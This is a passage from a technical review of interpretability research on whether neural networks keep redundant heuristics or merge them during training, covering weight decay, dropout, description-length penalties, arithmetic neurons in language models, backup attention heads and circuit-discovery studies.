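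One such network compensated by using several circles. It got 32.8% of all sums right using only one circle and 91.4% using three. Two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another, so the circles correct each other's errors. This is the situation the low-hanging fruit view describes.

The same network had three more circles that worked best where the first three were weak. With all six, it was right every time, but the extra three alone reached only 16.7% accuracy and contributed little to the final answers. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these three formed early to cover the gaps and that weight decay later pruned them, leaving visible traces in the embedding. If so, weight decay removed them after other circuits had made them redundant. Zhong and colleagues did not track the circles through training, so this remains a guess.

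Zhong and colleagues also gradually varied how much the networks could use attention. The trained networks shifted from pizza to clock, and some fell in between. The researchers suggest that an in-between network may run a clock on some circles and a pizza on others. If so, two different algorithms would coexist in a network with perfect accuracy.

### Decay that adds copies

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against merging. Schiffman trained two-layer transformers to add modulo 53 and looked for each network's *core*, a small set of directions in its activations that the task depends on. The networks generalized at around step 800 with a compact core of about 15 dimensions. When Schiffman continued training to step 20,000 with weight decay on, the core grew to about 50 dimensions, and the number of frequencies in use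 approached the maximum of 26. When Schiffman switched off weight decay after the networks had generalized, the core stayed compact.

Continued weight decay produced extra dimensions that were, in practice, backup copies the network didn't need. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, but the number Schiffman had to delete to reduce the network to chance performance rose a great deal.

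Schiffman explains this with the same arithmetic as the one-layer case. If each frequency has its own weights, and their squared size is the square of the frequency's amplitude, the smallest weights that reach a given margin use every frequency a little. By this formula, using all 26 takes about a tenth of the squared weight size that the best one alone would need. This result depends on the exponent being 2. If each frequency ran through three separate layers, the squared size of its weights would grow only as the amplitude to the power 2/3, and the solution with the smallest weights would use one frequency. So the observed spreading suggests that the frequencies in these transformers share most of their path through the network, or that the optimizer evens them out as idealized Adam does.

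Ding and colleagues found fewer frequencies under stronger decay, which seems to contradict this. But they varied the strength of decay from the start of training, when it determines which weak frequencies disappear, while Schiffman varied whether decay continued after the network had solved the task. The networks also differ, since a transformer's skip connections give signals shorter routes to the output than the stacked layers of Ding's network do. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that varies both factors in one architecture.

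Schiffman's runs also support the $1/(\eta\lambda)$ estimate of how long decay takes to act. The delay between memorizing and generalizing was proportional to the decay rate to the power −0.95, close to the predicted −1.

Weight decay can keep changing how a network represents information while barely affecting its accuracy. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) continued training a network that had already generalized on strings of nested brackets. Removing weight decay lowered accuracy by only 0.009, but it changed how the network stored the nesting depth. A linear readout explained 85% of the variation in depth with decay on and 99% with it off. In this network, late weight decay compressed the representation but did little to maintain the general rule.

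### Neurons that drop out of use

Single neurons can also be copies of one another, and at that level the details of the optimizer matter more than the loss. Sager and colleagues found that their networks used about 154 or 254 of 256 neurons, depending on how the learning signal was shared. In their explanation, a neuron stays in use if its learning signal is large compared with the part of its update that doesn't come from the gradient, which is weight decay in their standard setup.

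Sager and colleagues added the decay term to the gradient before Adam rescaled it. This version, called coupled weight decay, shrinks neurons with weak gradients more strongly, because Adam scales up the decay along with the gradient. Around 84 of the 256 neurons ended up nearly unused. When the researchers adjusted each neuron's decay to match its learning signal, almost all the neurons stayed in use, and accuracy was similar. The difference was larger at a width of 2,048 neurons, with 332 effective neurons under the standard rule and 2,046 when every neuron got an equal signal.

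The timing is relevant to claim (b). When the standard network first fitted its training data, its neurons contributed almost equally. The concentration happened during the delay before the network generalized, when training accuracy was already perfect, and changed little after that. Sager and colleagues also took networks that had generalized and switched them to the other learning rule for 30,000 further steps. The concentrated circuit spread out while test accuracy stayed above 95%. A circuit can therefore grow or shrink long after it starts working, depending on the learning rule. However, the training loss in these runs was about 0.04, much higher than in many of the experiments on claim (b).

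### Charging for every connection

An L2 penalty is very small for small weights, so a network can keep many of them with little added penalty. A penalty on each connection, whatever its size, should discourage duplicates much more. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, used a penalty based on description length, the measure from the earlier account of shortcuts, applied to the network itself. They store each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 has a short description, while 0.02234 has a long one because it is stored as 1117/50,000. Halving a weight does not shorten its description, so a second copy of a heuristic adds roughly its full description length to the penalty.

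They tested this on artificial languages, such as strings of matched brackets, for which they had recurrent networks that predict each next symbol with exactly the right probabilities. They included an exact network in the search and let it change both connections and weights under different penalties. The table gives the size of the resulting network in bits and, in brackets, how far its loss on test strings was from the best possible value:

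| Task | Exact network | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty (size limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched brackets | 113 | 113 (0.1%) | 753 (7.5%) | 1,140 (10.7%) | 353 (15.1%) |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 (−0.4%) | 1,268 (1.0%) | 1,200 (1.4%) | 3,004 (7.0%) |
| Toy English | 870 | 414 (2.0%) | 1,215 (12.6%) | 1,330 (21.0%) | 2,625 (39.4%) |

With L1 or L2, the search moved away from the exact solution. The larger networks fitted chance patterns in the training sample, and neither penalty was strong enough to prevent this. The description-length penalty preserved the exact solution for brackets. For the other two tasks, where Abudy and colleagues had built the exact networks by hand, it cut their size by more than half with little or no loss of accuracy. The search could add or remove parts and adjust weights, but it had no step that merged two parts, so it simplified the networks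 by deleting parts.

Part of the advantage came from letting the search change the architecture. When the connections were fixed and only the weights could change, L1 and L2 networks for the bracket task were only 1.1% and 1.2% from the best loss. The larger obstacle is that gradient descent can't minimize description length, because the number of bits jumps as a weight changes. Abudy and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which mutates a population of networks and keeps the better ones. Their experiment shows that a description-length penalty would favour the compact solution, but not that ordinary training could find it.

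*MINAR* (2026) used gradient descent with an L1 penalty to train networks to carry out standard algorithms, and the circuits kept getting sparser after the networks had generalized. One network did well on test data after about 1,000 epochs, but the circuit it ended up using could not do the task by itself until about epoch 3,000. The paper contrasts this with earlier reports of "vestigial circuits", leftover heuristics that regularization has to prune later. In its own networks, the penalty refined a solution that was already general.

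*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) tests a much stricter limit in language models by forcing most weights to be exactly zero during training. The researchers pruned sparse and dense models of similar loss down to the smallest circuit that could still do a simple task. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. When the researchers deleted only the circuit from a sparse model, performance on the task collapsed. The model therefore had no adequate backup elsewhere, which is what a limit on the number of weights should produce.

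The smaller circuits are weaker evidence that separate heuristics merged. A dense network may spread one computation over many neurons, and packing that computation into fewer neurons would shrink the circuit without reducing the number of heuristics. The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that one weight can play a different role in each of several circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an interpretable role, a far larger fraction than in a dense model.

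This simplicity reduces capability. The follow-up describes the sparse models as retaining "some language modeling capability", and a comparison at equal loss leaves out whatever extra size or training the sparse model needed to reach that loss. A network with few connections can't hold many partly useful heuristics, and in language those heuristics may account for much of the performance.

### Dropout and backup copies

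Dropout, by contrast, directly encourages a network to keep duplicate heuristics. Suppose a single neuron supplies a logit of 6.9, giving a loss of 0.001, and training switches each neuron off 10% of the time. When this neuron is off, the logit is 0 and the loss is 0.69, so the average loss is 0.070. If two neurons supply half the logit each, the average is only 0.013. (This ignores the usual scaling-up of the neurons that stay on.) The complete network has the same loss in both cases, but dropout keeps producing errors after the complete network has fitted the data, and a second copy reduces them.

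The number of layers makes no difference here. If neuron $j$ contributes $c_j$ to the logit and dropout switches it off with probability $q$, the logit varies with variance

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j c_j^2,$$

this time with the usual scaling. For a fixed total, the variance is lowest when all neurons contribute equally. Dropout therefore resembles the one-layer L2 penalty and favours spreading. It may also align the neurons, because if each one has to supply the same share on every example, they all end up responding in the same way. Label noise produced a similar state in the theorem of Gatmiry and colleagues, with one rule and many copies of it.

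Deletion tests by Sager and colleagues agree with this, since spread-out circuits kept more of their accuracy when random neurons were deleted. But concentrated circuits adapted about twice as fast from addition to subtraction, largely by drawing on neurons that had been nearly unused.

A network can store many copies of one heuristic without learning a second. If 50 neurons carry the colour of a digit, a dropout rate of 10% leaves about 45 of them on at any time. Colour still gives the right answer, so shape gets hardly any additional learning signal. This would help explain why dropout failed to make the half-moon network use its second coordinate, since that network had 500 hidden neurons to store the first. To create a strong signal for shape, training would have to switch off all the colour neurons together or remove the colour from some of the images.

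## Are the parallel circuits in language models redundant, and does training merge them?

Language models are trained on text without planted cues, so researchers have to examine a trained model's internals to find out whether it has duplicate heuristics. The most directly relevant study is about arithmetic.

### Arithmetic from partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* examined four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, on short sums such as "226 − 68 =". To find which parts mattered, the researchers ran the model on one sum, replaced a single part's output with its output on a different sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities shifted from the first answer to the second. Few attention heads had much effect, and those that did copied a number or the operator to the last position in the text. Most of the remaining computation happened in the MLPs, the blocks that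 contain a transformer's neurons. When the researchers held everything outside this circuit of heads and MLPs at its average activation, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

A simple classifier could read the answer from the activations at the last position, but only from layer 16 onwards, so the researchers focused on neurons in the later layers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to solve the arithmetic problems correctly. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation.

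One of these neurons activates on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a digit pattern, a remainder after division or the size of one of the numbers. To classify the neurons, the researchers compared the problems that activated each one most with the problems that each candidate rule covers, and counted a match if the overlap was above 60%. This matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic.

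One such rule seldom determines the answer by itself. For 226 − 68, the rule for results from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates, and adding a rule for results ending in 8 would narrow these to 158, 168 and 178. The model needs several rules to get 158, so the rules are largely complementary.

The heuristics also overlap, though. When the researchers switched off every neuron of one type, accuracy on the sums that the type covers fell from 95% to about 66% on average. They give two reasons why it didn't fall further. Some neurons miss sums that their rule should cover, and other types of heuristic still promote the right answer. Only the second reason is redundancy. They also recorded only whether the answer was right. Removing a type may lower the model's confidence without changing its answer, which would still raise the loss, so the remaining accuracy doesn't measure how many of the heuristics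 are redundant.

Sums that the model got wrong had more relevant heuristic neurons, on average, than sums it got right, but together those neurons added slightly less to the correct logit. The model's heuristics for these sums seem to be too weak rather than too few. Its errors on them still provide a learning signal as long as such sums appear in the training text. This fits the low-hanging fruit view better than the starvation view.

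### How the rules formed during pretraining

If training merges heuristics into general circuits, a single procedure for addition might have replaced some of these rules over time. The researchers checked this in Pythia-6.9B, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training. They examined the model every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000.

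The final heuristics formed gradually. At earlier checkpoints, the neurons that would hold the same heuristic at the end of training accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total effect on average. The researchers found no sign that a different mechanism did the arithmetic earlier and then faded, since switching off 25 relevant heuristic neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint.

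This counts against the merging view, at least for arithmetic in this model. Another 120,000 steps produced more of the same kind of rule, and no general algorithm took over. However, about a fifth of the heuristics' effect at the earlier checkpoints came from neurons that later lost their role. Some of those neurons may have lost it because others did the same job better, and some may have switched to a different rule, which the comparison would also count as a loss. The measurements can't separate these cases, and they don't cover the first 23,000 steps, when any very crude early method would have appeared and disappeared.

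The researchers suggest that models learn these heuristics early and keep reinforcing them, perhaps overfitting to simple strategies. They leave open whether regularization would help. The earlier calculation about depth gives some reason to doubt that it would, at least when the penalty is L2 and the duplicates are single neurons.

### One set of neurons for symbols, words and code

A model could also duplicate its arithmetic rules across formats, with one set for equations and another for word problems. On the same 2,520 multiplications, Llama-3-8B got 75.4% right when they were written as equations, 96.9% as Python code and 65.3% as word problems. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) investigated whether the model uses different neurons for different formats in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*

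Separate rankings of the late-layer neurons for each format agreed best near the top, among the first 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Keeping only the shared neurons and holding the other late-layer neurons at their average activations preserved most of the performance, although multiplication and division needed larger sets. Switching off only the shared neurons severely reduced performance, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

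They then took arithmetic problems that the model solved in another format but not as an equation, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that it fails when its neurons are in the wrong state.

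The shared neurons are good evidence of reuse. The copying test is weaker evidence about why the failures happen, because many of these neurons promote particular answers. Copying their activations may just transfer the answer already computed in the successful run. The neurons' roles also varied somewhat between formats. On average, only 30.6% had exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three, although the sets overlapped substantially.

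A model that reuses neurons across formats didn't necessarily merge separate circuits during training. It may have used the same neurons from the beginning, as the bias towards shared pathways that Saxe and colleagues describe would predict. A shared set of neurons can also implement overlapping rules, so the heuristics for a single operation could still be redundant.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) found that Anthropic's Claude also adds by parallel routes. For 36 + 59, one route makes a rough estimate of the total ("around 92", as *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* describes it), and another works out the last digit. If the estimate narrows the total to between 88 and 97, a last digit of 5 leaves only 95. The routes are not redundant, because neither gives the answer alone.

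### Backups that appear after damage

Some parts of a language model seem to duplicate others, but the duplication shows only when a part stops working. In a well-known case, Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They found attention heads that copy the right name to the output. When they switched those heads off, other heads that had been largely inactive took over much of the copying. The researchers called these backup heads.

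*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar behaviour in factual recall. When the researchers knocked out one attention layer, another increased its effect on the answer and partly made up for the loss. They found this surprising because nothing knocks out a layer in normal use, so the backup looks like a waste of parameters. They saw the effect even in models trained without dropout, which could otherwise have explained it.

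They also did not establish how common the effect is across ordinary text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for single attention heads in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the model's training data. Many heads in the later layers had some backup, and the pattern held across model families and sizes, but the repair was imperfect and varied in strength between heads.

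This kind of compensation doesn't always require a second circuit. Transformers rescale their activations before computing the logits, so if removing a head shortens the combined activation vector from length 10 to 9, every remaining contribution grows by 11%. The model then seems to recover slightly, although no part of it has taken over the missing function.

When a head does take over for a knocked-out one, its origin is uncertain. It might be useful redundancy that handles inputs on which the main head fails, and the knockout may resemble those inputs. It might also be an older heuristic that training never removed, as in claim (b). Knockouts in a finished model look the same in either case. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a record of when each head learned its role and how removing it affected the loss at the time.

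### Two circuits with almost no overlap

More recent work suggests that a model may contain many circuits for one task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, treated GPT-2 as a graph in which each edge carries one component's output to another. They set most edges to zero and searched for a small set that still let the model pick the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Then they searched again, with a penalty for reusing edges from the first set.

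Both circuits got every sentence right. The first had 1,158 edges and the second 1,289, out of about 32,500 in the model. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either circuit. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Eight other tasks gave similar results, with overlaps between 5.1% and 11.0%.

These look like two complete duplicates, and Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that both are active in normal operation, but another of their measurements makes this doubtful. When they removed the first circuit and kept the other 96% of the model's edges, accuracy was 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Nearly all of the second circuit remained, so if it were a working duplicate, the model should still have chosen the right name. Removing the second circuit instead was just as damaging. Perhaps the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works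 only when the rest of the model is inactive. The search also favoured circuits whose removal breaks the task, so the damage partly reflects the method.

The circuits also have more in common than their small overlap suggests. After 20 searches, 7,382 edges had appeared in at least one circuit and only 11 had appeared in all of them. Yet those 11 edges, with everything else set to zero, gave more than 90% accuracy. Three of them, which form a chain from the input through the first MLP and one attention head in a late layer to the output, reached 86.7%.

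Tests of this chain in the full model provide stronger evidence of redundancy. Removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. In a simple chain, removing one edge should do as much damage as removing two. The edges must therefore also belong to other routes, and the model can evidently compensate for losing one edge but not two.

There is a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. A thousand edges out of 32,500 can be chosen in more than $10^{1900}$ ways. Each edge adds something to the final score, and the right name only has to score higher than the wrong one. Chen, Jin and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that very different sets of edges can then produce the same answers. This would be true even of a model that had learned a single mechanism spread over many components. A successful search therefore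 shows that a subnetwork *can* do the task, but not that gradient descent built it as a separate heuristic or that the intact model relies on it.

### Different circuits, same computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether such structural differences mean anything. They used a copying task in which a model sees A B C D, later sees A B C, and should predict D. They built versions of the task from rare, medium-frequency and common words and ran a standard circuit search three times on each version. Across five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this gave 75 circuits.

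The circuits for rare and common words looked different, and those for rare words were larger. But edges found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. A core of edges shared by most versions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Repeating the search with new examples from the same frequency range also changed the circuit without changing what it computed. The search removes edges one at a time if removing them does little harm to performance. When several edges can replace one another, small differences in the examples determine which ones it keeps.

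To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the text when given one cue and answering from memory when given another. The circuit search and the transfer tests both detected the difference in six networks where switching off components had already shown that the rules used different parts.

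This makes it likely that the copying circuits are alternative descriptions of one mechanism. They are therefore weak evidence for starvation, because there may be no separate heuristics that training failed to merge. They also aren't evidence that training merged anything. The transfer tests could have missed small advantages and specialization inside single components.

Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a better example from a larger model. Dutta and others found that when Llama-2 7B reasons step by step, several pathways generate the answer in parallel, drawing variously on the question, worked examples in the prompt and the reasoning so far. These sources can fail separately, like the two forecasters with independent information, so the pathways together may well lower the loss even if each is often right alone.

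### A task without a strong backup

Redundancy does not seem to be universal. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) searched four models for the circuit that distinguishes living agents from inanimate causes. For example, "The victim was examined by the" is likely to be followed by a person, and "The victim was blinded by the" by an object or event. In one model, 1.74% of the edges were sufficient for this distinction, and in the others between 7% and 13% were.

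Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced the effect to less than a tenth of its normal size in every model. Removing other sets of 20 edges did no comparable damage. Punzo and colleagues then removed the circuit and repeated the search on what was left, but they found no strong replacement. Circuits found using three different samples of sentences overlapped by 80% to 100%, much more than in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. But part of the difference comes from the method, because no penalty pushed these searches toward different circuits.

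The circuits could contain duplicate heuristics even though no backup appeared. One of the most important edges in these circuits runs from the input to the first MLP, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. If two later heuristics both depend on this information, cutting that edge disables both. The result rules out a strong, fully separate backup that this method could find, but it doesn't rule out overlap in later layers.

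The circuits also covered only part of the behaviour. They usually kept working when either the sentences or the type of noun expected at the end changed, but not when both did. With both changed, GPT-2's circuit chose correctly 5% of the time, compared with 86% for the whole model. Other parts of the model must handle some versions of the distinction, which suggests that several mechanisms each cover a different range of cases.

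### Are the mechanisms fractured?

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* calls a representation *fractured* when it has separate mechanisms for one concept, and *entangled* when things that should be independent affect one another. The paper hypothesizes that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce both problems. In the ideal alternative, a unified factored representation, each concept has one reusable mechanism, and separate concepts have separate mechanisms.

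The main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. A small network drew each picture by turning the coordinates of each pixel into a colour. One line of breeding produced a picture of a skull. The researchers trained a second network with the same architecture by gradient descent until it drew a virtually identical skull, then compared the two networks.

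In the bred network, the left and right sides match from the early layers onwards, so both come largely from the same computation, whereas the trained network shows symmetry only in its output. Changing single weights in the bred network could alter the size of the mouth while leaving a recognizable skull, but such changes in the trained network distorted the picture and broke its symmetry.

This comparison clearly shows that two networks can produce the same output with very different internal structures. It is weaker evidence about small gradients, because the network was trained on every pixel of a single picture and the loss didn't favor treating the two sides alike as long as both were correct. An earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley also suggests that gradient starvation isn't necessary for the effect. They used Picbreeder's gradient-free evolutionary algorithm to reproduce a fixed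 target picture. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the ones visitors had bred, so pursuing a fixed target seems to produce needlessly large networks even without gradient descent.

The paper's own explanation is the order of learning. Visitors to Picbreeder found symmetry first and the skull later, so the skull inherited the symmetry. A network that learns the two sides separately would have to reconcile them afterwards, which the researchers think is probably difficult, if it is possible at all. The outcome is the same as in claim (b), but the obstacle is the difficulty of reorganizing the network rather than the size of the errors.

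The evidence from language models is less direct. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. The paper takes this as clear evidence that the model used different algorithms for different objects. But a single circuit would make the same mistakes if it received a distorted signal about the animals, which is how Naganna and colleagues explain failures across formats. Three attempts per question is also a very small sample.

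GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. The researchers consider two explanations that correct answers can't distinguish: more data may have unified the counting mechanisms, or may have given the model enough separate ones to cover the common cases.

Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly examined when unified representations arise and how to encourage them. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) attributes their absence to rarity, because few of the representations that solve a given problem meet the demanding constraint that unified ones must satisfy. On this account, a network could end up with fractured representations even if its gradients never became small.

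*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) found that the share of random starting weights that led to a compositional solution, rather than a fractured one, peaked at a particular combination of width and depth and fell as either moved away from it. Compositional solutions also lay in flatter regions of the loss than fractured ones at every size tested. Noise of the kind that Blanc and colleagues studied should favour flatter regions, so further training could in principle move a network from a fractured solution to a compositional one, but the flatness measurements don't show that it would.

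*Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes adding a term to the loss that rewards a network for regular activation patterns like those in Picbreeder's networks. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, models these patterns. Unlike the ordinary loss, the added term can favour one internal mechanism over another when both give the same outputs.

### Consolidation measured during pretraining

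The best evidence of consolidation in a language model comes from *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025), which studied checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of the model contains many blocks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. A text's pathway is the sequence of experts it uses, layer by layer. The researchers compared pathways by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other.

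They examined ten evenly spaced checkpoints, using training texts on which the loss had become low and stayed low. Early in training, the model processed most texts through nearly the same pathway. The pathways diverged as the model learned the texts, then became more alike again after the loss levelled off. This increase in similarity was greatest in the early layers, while pathways in the final layer continued to diverge.

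The model's use of experts also became more consistent from one layer to the next. Both trends closely tracked the model's benchmark scores. Across four subject areas, the correlation between pathway distance and accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98, while training loss predicted accuracy poorly.

The merging view would predict this result, which comes from a realistic model after the loss on those texts had stopped falling. But two texts can pass through the same large expert and activate different neurons inside it, so more similar pathways don't necessarily mean that two heuristics have merged. The correlations also come from at most ten checkpoints, and almost any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly over so few points.

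Bayat Makou and colleagues report that Tigges and others directly tracked the circuits for several simple tasks in Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. The components that carried out a task changed over time, but the algorithm stayed the same. Training evidently keeps moving functions between components without necessarily reducing the number of heuristics.

OLMoE's reorganization also does not show that tiny errors can drive consolidation. The loss had levelled off only on the selected texts, and the model was still learning from the rest of its data, much of which no model can predict perfectly. Because the same experts and routers process both, a change that improves predictions on unfamiliar text can alter how the model handles text it already predicts well, even if that text contributes almost no gradient.
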